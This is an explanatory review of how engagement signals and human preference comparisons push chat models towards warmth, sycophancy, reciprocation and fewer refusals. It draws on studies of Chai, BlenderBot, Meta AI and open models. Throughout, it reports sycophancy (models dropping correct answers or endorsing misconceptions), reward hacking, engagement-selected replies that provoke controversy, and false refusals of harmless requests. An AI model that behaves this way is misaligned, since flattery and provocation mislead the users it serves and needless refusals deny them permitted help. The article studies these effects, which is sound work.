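# How training for engagement shapes warmth, reciprocation and refusal in chat models

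## How user behaviour becomes a training signal

Some chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, are general assistants, while apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.AI offer models that play friends, partners or fictional characters. Developers train these models in stages, and the later stages need some measure of which replies are good. Traditionally, developers pay people to compare replies. They can also use what users do after a reply, such as writing again, pressing a heart or a thumbs-up, closing the app, or coming back the next week.

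An engagement signal is any such record that a developer takes as a sign that the user liked a reply or stayed interested. A reply can hold someone's attention because it is useful, but also because it is affectionate or flattering, or because it grants a request that the model should have declined. A model trained on the signal may pick up those habits along with the useful ones.

### The training pipeline

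Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a large neural network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3, a model that had been through the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

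Fine-tuning on example replies teaches the model to answer questions. The developer continues next-token prediction on a smaller collection of questions with good answers. The model learns tone as well as format from these examples, so cheerful examples can make it more cheerful before any user has reacted to its replies.

The developer then collects preference data. A rater reads a conversation with two candidate replies and marks the better one, which is far easier than writing a good reply. The chosen reply may still be incorrect, because the rater only compares it with the other one.

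These choices train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a reply in its context. Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same message, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

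When two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The formula does not include their reasons, so if raters pick the friendlier reply slightly more often, friendlier replies get slightly higher scores.

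In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less so. Left unchecked, this can push the model into repetition or nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

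average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. A larger β gives reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), so a reply that the starting model never writes still has zero probability. Because the penalty depends only on probabilities, it is the same whether the model becomes more flattering or more accurate, provided the KL divergence is the same.

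Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without changing the chat model. The system draws N candidate replies, scores them and shows the user the one with the highest score. In a related method, rejection sampling, the developer fine-tunes the chat model on the highest-scoring replies.

All these methods raise a score that stands in for something else, so they can all lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises the score in a way its designers did not want. Lambert gives as examples long, confident replies that are no more helpful than short ones, and strings of rare tokens that score well through a quirk of the reward model. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. A model that hacks its reward has improved at the measured task, but the measure was wrong. Whether a habit counts as hacking depends on what the designers wanted. If they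 wanted only longer conversations, a model that gets them by flattery is not hacking its reward.

### Where the reward comes from

Paid raters judge the text of a reply, either straight after it appears in a live test chat or later from a stored conversation. They follow written guidelines and can check facts, but they do not experience the results of following the advice. Their judgements can also depend on engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its character chatbots mainly on annotators' rankings of replies by how engaging they were.

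Explicit reactions, such as hearts and thumbs, come from the real user, usually soon after the reply, but they are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Meta AI trained on heart reactions and reports that users gave hearts to about 0.1 per cent of Meta AI's messages. Users can also react to the wrong message. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer that followed, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups undervalued the question that had made the answer possible.

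A continuation signal records whether the user sends another message after the model's reply. Every reply provides a data point within minutes. Meta's version counted a message sent within ten minutes, and the simplest version of the scheme Chai's developers used labelled a reply engaging if the user responded at all. But users also write back to complain, repeat a question or correct a mistake, and they stop writing when a short answer was all they needed.

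Retention is the share of users still active a set number of days after first use. Han and colleagues counted activity between days 8 and 14. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Chai's system, used day 30. Of the four sources, retention is the closest to what a company earns money from and the hardest to train on. The same users must stay with the same chatbot for the whole period, and nobody can tell which of several hundred replies brought them back. Both teams therefore trained on faster signals and used retention to choose or check them.

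Behavioural data also trains a different sort of reward model. A paired comparison holds the conversation constant because both replies answer the same message. With a heart or a continuation, there is normally one reply and one outcome, and the reward model estimates the probability of that outcome, which it can do partly from the topic or the user's mood. Nie and colleagues found that their models of user signals relied on the kind of conversation and on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in it, at the expense of the quality of the last reply.

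### Warmth, reciprocation, refusal and sycophancy

Warmth is friendly, empathetic or encouraging language, whatever content it accompanies. Suppose a user writes, "I'm so nervous about tomorrow's quiz. At least I know Sydney is the capital of Australia." A warm reply could still correct the mistake by saying, "Nerves are normal, and you've clearly put the work in. The capital is Canberra, though."

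Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. For example, a user writes, "I feel fine, so I'm stopping my antibiotics on day three," and the model answers, "Smart move. You know your body best." Sycophancy doesn't require warmth. If a user submits a business plan with no customers in it and the model replies, "The plan is superior to most. No changes required," the reply is cold but still flattering. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user's message reveals, which excludes praise and makes sycophancy easier to count.

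Reciprocation means answering a user's affection, confiding or attachment in kind. If a user writes "I missed you today," the reply "I missed you too, I kept thinking about you" reciprocates, while "It's good to hear from you, how was your day?" is warm without reciprocating.

Refusal is declining a request or a role. Asked to play a jealous boyfriend who checks the user's phone, a model might say, "I'd rather not play that part, but I can help you write the scene." A false refusal is a refusal of something harmless. Lambert reproduces a well-known case where an early chat model would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Refusal and tone vary separately. In another of Lambert's examples, researchers trained versions of one small model to be sarcastic, caring, casual or poetic, then asked each where to buy steroids. Every version declined in its own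 style.

### A worked example

Suppose a user shares a budget for a candle business and is delighted that it seems to cover the rent. It doesn't, because the budget contains an addition error. Reply A warmly agrees that the plan works, while reply B points out the error. One reward model scores each reply for helpfulness, and a second predicts whether the user will write back.

| | Helpfulness | Predicted continuation | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 1 |
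|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A (warm, agreeing) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Reply B (corrective) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.40 |

The developer adds the two scores, giving helpfulness a weight of 1 and continuation a weight of w. Reply A totals 0.6 + 0.9w and reply B totals 0.8 + 0.6w, so A scores higher than B when w exceeds two thirds. At that threshold, continuation makes up 40 per cent of the total weight, so the agreeing reply can win even when helpfulness has more weight.

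How sharply the model's behaviour changes near the threshold depends on the training method. Suppose the starting model writes a reply like A 30 per cent of the time and one like B the rest. Under best-of-four sampling with w just below two thirds, the user sees A only if all four candidates are like A, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. With w just above two thirds, one A among the four is enough, so the user sees A 76 per cent of the time. Under reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the share of A changes more gradually as w rises. At w = 1 and β = 10, training raises it from 30 to 54 per cent.

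A third reply, C, corrects the error warmly and scores 0.8 for both helpfulness and continuation. C beats B at any positive weight w, and A beats C only when w exceeds 2. So a continuation reward can make a model warmer without making it sycophantic, provided that the model sometimes writes replies like C and that users respond to kindness rather than agreement.

### The hypothesis in four links

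The claim that engagement training makes models more affectionate, more flattering or less willing to refuse consists of four linked claims, each of which could be false by itself.

1. Users respond more to certain relational behaviour. Experiments from the 1990s, which Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, review, found that people preferred computers that used flattery and praise and that matched their own personality. Most such work covers a single session, though, and preferring a machine in a laboratory is not the same as writing back to it or returning after a month.

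2. The reward model learns this. It might instead learn to recognise romantic role-play, say, and score every reply in such a conversation highly. That would do nothing to favour one reply over another.

3. Training amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues prove when this happens. With a fixed reward, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's own replies, it goes together with higher values of exp(β × reward). Under light pressure that comes down to whether replies with the behaviour score higher on average than replies without it. Under heavy pressure a few replies with extreme scores can dominate, and even reverse the direction. A behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, or almost always shows, barely moves. They apply the theorem to sycophancy, but it holds for any behaviour that can be scored within fixed limits, reciprocation and refusal included.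 *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) builds on the same premise, that reward models absorb the biases of the people behind the data and training then enlarges them.

4. Other rewards fail to hold it back. In the candle example the helpfulness score does hold it back, up to a weight of two thirds. Refusals put more strain on this link, because users rarely reward them. Han and colleagues saw their heart-reaction model mark down refusals that were justified. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to pull the other way.

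A chatbot's warmth or clinginess is weak evidence that it was trained for engagement, because other things can produce the same manner. The example replies it learned from may have been effusive, the paid raters may have preferred effusiveness, or the operator may have asked for it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. Lambert likewise attributes the early false refusals partly to system prompts and partly to training. The cleanest test is to train two models identically except for the weight on the engagement signal and then compare their replies.

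## What human comparisons reward before any engagement signal is added

Developers normally add an engagement reward to a model already trained on comparisons of replies. Human comparisons tend to favour agreement slightly and penalise refusals heavily, so a model can learn to agree more and refuse less without any engagement signal.

### Agreement in the comparison data

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user objected "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

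To see whether raters had encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public set of comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the rater's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, taking the difference between the two scores to be a weighted sum of the features:

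r(A) − r(B) = α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight, estimated from the raters' choices. The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of unseen choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, so if two replies differed in only one feature, people would choose the favoured one at most about 56 times in 100.

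A user's belief is often true, and a good reply should then agree with it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore graded the user's claim as well as the reply. They compared hh-rlhf with data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people send a message to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply, and with Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. In hh-rlhf, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest when the user was right.

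When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. One possible reason is that Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, so they may hold the mistaken view themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters partly reward agreement with themselves, so that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies. The Arena figure is consistent with this, but the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions, and hh-rlhf has a larger gap than Arena across all claims. The conjecture matters for engagement training because hearts, follow-up messages and return visits always come from the person who wrote the message.

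### What optimisation does with the leaning

Sharma and colleagues also optimised against the reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained on human choices for helpfulness and AI judgements for harmlessness. In one test, they sampled N replies from an earlier Claude model and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Raising N from 1 to 32 made the selected replies less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise text because the user liked it. The two procedures used different starting models and prompts, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

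A further test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. An explained correction usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who held the false beliefs, and they could not look anything up. Raters may therefore reward some sycophancy because they cannot tell which reply is right, rather than because they like flattery.

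Shapira and colleagues work out when such choices produce a biased reward. Take a message that reveals a false belief, and pair every reply that agrees with every reply that corrects it. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing reply in a pair, the bias is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, an ideal reward model scores agreeing replies higher on average exactly when B is positive. Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose they win 60 per cent of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but the tenth correction is so good that it wins 99 per cent of the time. Converting these rates to log-odds gives B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so corrections have the higher average score. A strong preference for a few excellent corrections can therefore outweigh a mild general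 preference for agreement.

To see how often current reward models favour agreement over correction, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common as N grew, while on the rest it became rarer. That could explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts.

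Newer reward models still favour sycophancy, but less strongly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested each of five reward models only on questions where it picked the right answer when the user suggested nothing. All five shifted towards the user's suggestion when there was one, the four newer models much less than the older one. Replacing human raters with an AI does not necessarily help either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI made the comparisons using a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

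A reward model can also differ from the human judgments it imitates. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied one stylistic feature at a time and found that reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. Small biases in the data can also have large effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight preference for longer replies.

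### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Raters dislike refusals much more than they like agreement. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena votes on single-message conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier that matched those labels 88 per cent of the time, and used it to label the rest.

The classifier separates ethical from technical reasons for holding back. In an ethical refusal, the model cites harm, law or propriety, as in "I cannot help with that request as it may cause harm." In a technical refusal, it cites a lack of ability or information, such as having no access to live prices. In a disclaimer, it raises either concern but still attempts the task. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) then had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs.

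| Type of reply | Share of replies | Users' win rate | Users' win rate against an ordinary answer | Wins per loss: users | Wins per loss: GPT-4o | Wins per loss: Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | – | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
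| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The 4 per cent figure is the most informative, because both replies in such a pair answer the same message. The overall rate of 8 per cent includes pairs in which both models refused. The comparison between ethical and technical refusals is less controlled, since the two tend to follow different kinds of request. Pasch suggests that users take an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves and a technical one as an ordinary limitation, but the voting data do not include users' reasons.

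Some of the penalty falls on false refusals. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 30 per cent of the messages that drew an ethical refusal, and the others included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Even on flagged messages, ethical refusals won 11 per cent of votes and lost 43 per cent. Refusals did better when they were longer or closer to the wording of the request.

Model judges were more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but not towards technical ones. After adjustment for length and similarity to the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered a reply's win rate by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. A developer who replaces human votes with such judges' verdicts therefore weakens the pressure against ethical refusals, even if the judges agree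 with people on most other replies.

Arena voters are self-selected and may be unusually keen to test limits, but experiments elsewhere point the same way. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated flat refusals worst and partial compliance least badly. How the model responded explained about 22 per cent of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent explained almost none. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were less satisfied with an admission of inability than with a made-up answer, though an explanation helped. Meta's reward model trained on heart reactions marked down justified refusals, a pattern already found in ordinary votes.

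These votes also predate the newest models, whose refusals read differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models mostly refused without giving a reason, while most of the newer models tested gave ethical reasons. Ninety-two per cent of the reasons Claude Opus 4.6 gave were ethical. The votes therefore can't show whether users dislike these fuller refusals as much as the old formulaic ones.

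### Pretraining, example replies or comparisons

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so the preference for agreement in the comparison data does not prove that the comparisons made models sycophantic. The sycophancy could have come from pretraining text, in which people often defer to one another, or from the example replies used in fine-tuning.

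Developers of a few open models publish a copy after each training stage, which lets researchers see when a habit appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such families. Their preference stage uses direct preference optimisation or a similar method, which trains the chat model on chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The table gives sycophancy scores as percentages. The first test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer after objections. The second measures how often it agrees with a user's stated opinion, where 50 would be neutral. The third covers personal advice and measures emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

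| Test | Model | After pretraining | After example replies | After comparisons | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
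| Sycophancy in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Comparisons raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Emotional validation, the part of these tests closest to warmth, rose sharply at the example-reply stage in every family. Yang and colleagues also looked for training data that activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were collections of example replies, and the top ones tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased". This evidence is only suggestive, because a dataset can activate the pattern without having caused the behaviour.

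*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect for one of the same models, OLMo 3, whose sycophantic agreement on the paper's test more than doubled at the preference stage. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the chosen replies was relative to the model that wrote the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became. For Tülu 3, a GPT model had judged the pairs. These results are therefore little evidence about human raters, and a small effect at this stage does not rule out that human raters reward sycophancy. Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier in training, because other companies' models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of the example replies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace that influence.

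Some of the disagreement comes from treating different behaviours as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model favoured its own answer and how much of that lead a user's claim removed. A claim that removes 1.5 points would change the answer of a model with a 1-point lead, but not of one with a 2-point lead. A model can therefore change its answer less often after training simply because it has become more confident.

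In a comparison of 13 model versions from five families, base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved every one of them more than an unreliable person's. Dropping an answer after only "Are you sure?" was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model with later training. Yang and colleagues did see base models abandon answers, but the objections in their tests escalated to arguments and citations, which may have acted more like an authority's claims.

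Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested causation more directly by changing only the reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B repeatedly on the same prompts, with an AI judge that either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or rewarded its opposite. Across 20 values, emphasis raised inappropriate agreement from 36.9 to 39.9 per cent on average, and supportiveness produced the largest difference, 6 points. The judge's instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", so the experiment does not show that a kind tone alone leads to agreement. The researchers had also picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement. When they tested 20 random values, some increased it and others reduced it.

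Votes like those in Chatbot Arena don't explain why chat models refuse requests, because voters tend to prefer answers to refusals. Developers have to train models to refuse by using example replies or separate safety judgements, such as the AI ratings of harmlessness that Anthropic used for Claude 2.

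## Chai and BlenderBot: rewarding replies and longer conversations

The clearest published account of a system built on a continuation signal comes from Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app. The system, which Irvine and colleagues described in 2023, is now outdated. It used the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made the replies bland. But the paper explains how Chai made the labels and reports how real users responded, and few later accounts do both.

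### How Chai labelled replies

Chai's developers labelled each chatbot reply by how close it came to the end of the conversation. They chose a number K, counted the last K chatbot replies of every conversation as unengaging, and counted all earlier ones as engaging. They did not pay people to mark replies as good or bad. Chai's own account of the project calls such labels inaccurate and biased for this purpose, because it is harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is correct.

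In a conversation with eight chatbot replies and K = 2, replies 1 to 6 count as engaging, because the user sent at least two more messages after each of them. Replies 7 and 8 count as unengaging. With K = 1, only reply 8 would count as unengaging. A larger K allows for the possibility that users begin to lose interest a little before they leave. In a live test, K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and larger values did not help further. The paper has "X%" where the size of the gain should be.

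The rule often mislabels individual replies. A user may leave after reply 8 because their bus has arrived. Chai itself ended some conversations by limiting free users to 70 messages a day, and the last replies before that limit would also count as unengaging. Reply 3 counts as engaging even if the user's next message was a complaint about it. Random errors, like the one caused by the bus, mostly cancel out over millions of conversations, but if users reliably write back to argue, the labels systematically favour replies that start arguments.

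Chai's second signal came from a button in the app that let users ask for a different reply to the same message. The developers labelled regenerated replies as bad and all others as good. A reply counted as engaging under a combined label only if it passed both tests. If the user in the example had regenerated reply 4, only replies 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 would count as engaging under the combined label. Chai was serving over 70 million replies a day, and users regenerated about 20 per cent of them, which gave 14 million regeneration signals a day, compared with 6 million conversation endings.

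A small reward model, usually a version of GPT-2, learned to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. Chai then used best-of-four sampling, in which GPT-J generated four candidate replies and the user saw the one with the highest score. GPT-J's weights did not change, so the reward model could only select from replies that GPT-J already produced. If 1 per cent of GPT-J's candidates declared love, at most about 4 per cent of the replies that users saw could do so, even if the reward model always scored such declarations highest.

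In best-of-four sampling, all four candidates answer the same message, so a reward model that relied only on the earlier conversation, such as its topic or the user's mood, would score them all the same and could not affect the choice. If conversations grew longer in a live test, the reward model must have learned something about the replies themselves.

### The live tests

In its standard A/B test, Chai gave one group of users the plain chatbot and another the same chatbot with a reward model, followed both for at least twelve hours, and compared the mean number of user messages per conversation. Reward models trained on 12 million labelled replies raised the mean by 50.87 per cent with continuation labels and by 20.59 per cent with regeneration labels. About 84 per cent of star ratings gave the full four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars raised the mean by only 1.2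 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

Each tenfold increase in labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only 5. The same small reward model lengthened conversations by 28 per cent in one test and 37 per cent in another, so small differences between tests mean little. But the gap between 51 and 21 per cent is too large to be explained by this variation.

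In a longer test, Chai followed new users for thirty days. It assigned each user to the plain chatbot or to one of three reward models, which differed only in their labels. The table shows changes relative to the plain chatbot.

| Label used for training | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
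| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The retention figures are relative. If 10 per cent of the plain chatbot's users were still active on day 30, a gain of 30.3 per cent would bring that to 13 per cent. The paper does not give the actual rate.

Continuation labels increased conversation length the most and retention the least. Retention was 12.6 points higher with the no-regeneration label, about twice the margin of error for such a difference. It was another 5.6 points higher with the combined label, but that is within the margin of error, so the test doesn't establish that adding continuation to the no-regeneration label brought more people back.

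### Why length and retention came apart

Part of the explanation is that conversation length is averaged over conversations, while retention is measured by how many users return. Suppose one chatbot exchanges 40 messages with a user who never comes back, and another exchanges ten messages with its user every day for a month. The first has the higher average length even though it lost its user. Short return visits lower the average, so a chatbot that is good at bringing people back can look worse on length.

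The average also leaves out the longest conversations. Half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but about 1 per cent had more than 500, which made the mean too unstable to compare. Irvine and colleagues therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is sensible for an A/B test, but it excludes the conversations in which strong attachment seems most likely to show.

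The two labels also record different events. Someone who regenerates a reply has rejected that particular reply and stayed to see another. People end conversations for many reasons unrelated to the last reply. A reply can also prolong a conversation without making the user any happier, for instance by ending on a cliffhanger or saying something the user feels bound to dispute. A reward model trained on continuation would favour such replies, even though the user might not return the next day.

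The regeneration rate fell by about the same amount under all three labels, so the table gives little support to the idea that the no-regeneration label kept more users because they saw fewer bad replies. But the rate comes only from people who were still chatting. If annoyed users of the continuation version left early, they also stopped pressing the regenerate button, which would make that version look better than it was. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

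Irvine and colleagues measured length, regenerations, star ratings and retention, but not warmth, reciprocation or refusal, so their results don't show what the chosen replies were like. The reward model could have produced every gain in the table by choosing replies that were more affectionate, more dramatic or more coherent. Even if they had measured refusal, the test would have been a poor one. The paper describes no stage at which GPT-J learned to refuse anything, so its candidate replies may have contained few refusals to select against.

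### Chai's training since 2023

Irvine and colleagues presented best-of-four sampling as a first step towards training the chat model itself. In its account of the 2023 system, Chai announced a follow-up on using reinforcement learning to match the results of best-of-N sampling with a single reply. Reinforcement learning changes the chat model's weights, so it could make rare habits more than four times as common, which best-of-four sampling cannot do.

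Chai's earlier account had called retention its "north star" and conversation length an easier-to-measure stand-in. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest" and made time spent their main objective instead. They tested a chatbot that picked one of three models at random to write each reply, with each model still using a reward model to select its reply.

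Retention and time spent again gave different results. One of the three models, Vicuna, started with lower retention than the comparison model but then lost users more slowly than any other version. People spent about as much time with it as with the comparison model. They spent far more time with the blend of all three, which also beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The comparison with GPT-3.5 does not isolate the reward model's contribution, because the blend differed from GPT-3.5 in several other ways.

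The company now works with far larger models. Chai's *AI Post Training* announces reinforcement learning with ten times as much computing power on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, but does not say what the reward is. On its *Applied Research* page, Chai judges progress by "metrics such as monetization and engagement", and elsewhere on its website it describes its language models as "optimized for entertainment". None of these publications reports how the training affected the tone of the replies.

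The closest thing to a description comes second-hand from VoiceRank's *Blurring Reality*, a summary of a podcast episode that Chai sponsored. It mentions a discussion of what happens when a model trained for engagement starts ending every message with a question. This behavior is plausible, since questions prompt users to reply, but the account is an anecdote without figures.

### What continuation labels did to BlenderBot

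In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) looked at both whether users replied and what they wrote. They used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had opened to the public, sent between August 2022 and January 2023. Their "replied" label, which is the same as Chai's with K = 1, counts a chatbot message as good if the user answers it at all. Some of their other labels require the answer to have at least 5 or 20 words, and others also require a classifier to rate it as positive or joyful.

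For each label, the researchers trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 20 sampled replies. As in Chai's 2023 system, the chat model's weights stayed fixed. GPT-3.5 checked 200 of the chosen replies for various behaviours, and its answers matched the researchers' own more than 90 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. In the table, "lead" is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

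| How the system chose the reply | Lead over ordinary replies | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| BlenderBot's own probability | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
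| Positive answer of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful answer of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that were likely to get another message from the user made BlenderBot more controversial and, if anything, less friendly. Choosing replies that were likely to get a joyful answer halved the controversial replies and reduced the unfriendly ones. Pang and colleagues describe this as a contrast between conversation length and positive sentiment, but they tested length only one message ahead. They also tried labels based on everything the user wrote later in the conversation, but abandoned them because the reward models were right less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

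With 200 replies per row, chance could easily explain some of the smaller differences, such as the 25 unfriendly replies under the "replied" label against 18 for ordinary BlenderBot. The increase in controversial replies, from 34 to 49, is stronger evidence of a real difference but still borderline. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of signal is much stronger. The "replied" label produced 49 controversial replies and 25 unfriendly ones, compared with 17 and 12 under "joyful".

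Pang and colleagues suggest that the "replied" label favours messages that provoke the user into answering. That's reasonable, but they never showed the newly chosen replies to BlenderBot's users, so nobody knows whether those replies would have drawn more answers. Another possible explanation is that people in the middle of an argument tend to keep writing, and a chatbot in an argument tends to write controversial things. A reward model trained on the stored conversations could learn that controversial messages get answers, even if the user would have answered a mild one just as readily.

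The "replied" label also left little room for improvement. The reward model already gave BlenderBot's ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, and selection raised that to 0.999. When nearly every candidate scores close to the maximum, small errors in the reward model can determine which one is selected. That may be why crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the ordinary ones, but clearly preferred replies selected to get a joyful answer or an answer of at least 20 words. The crowdworkers' instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly, which gave friendlier replies an advantage.

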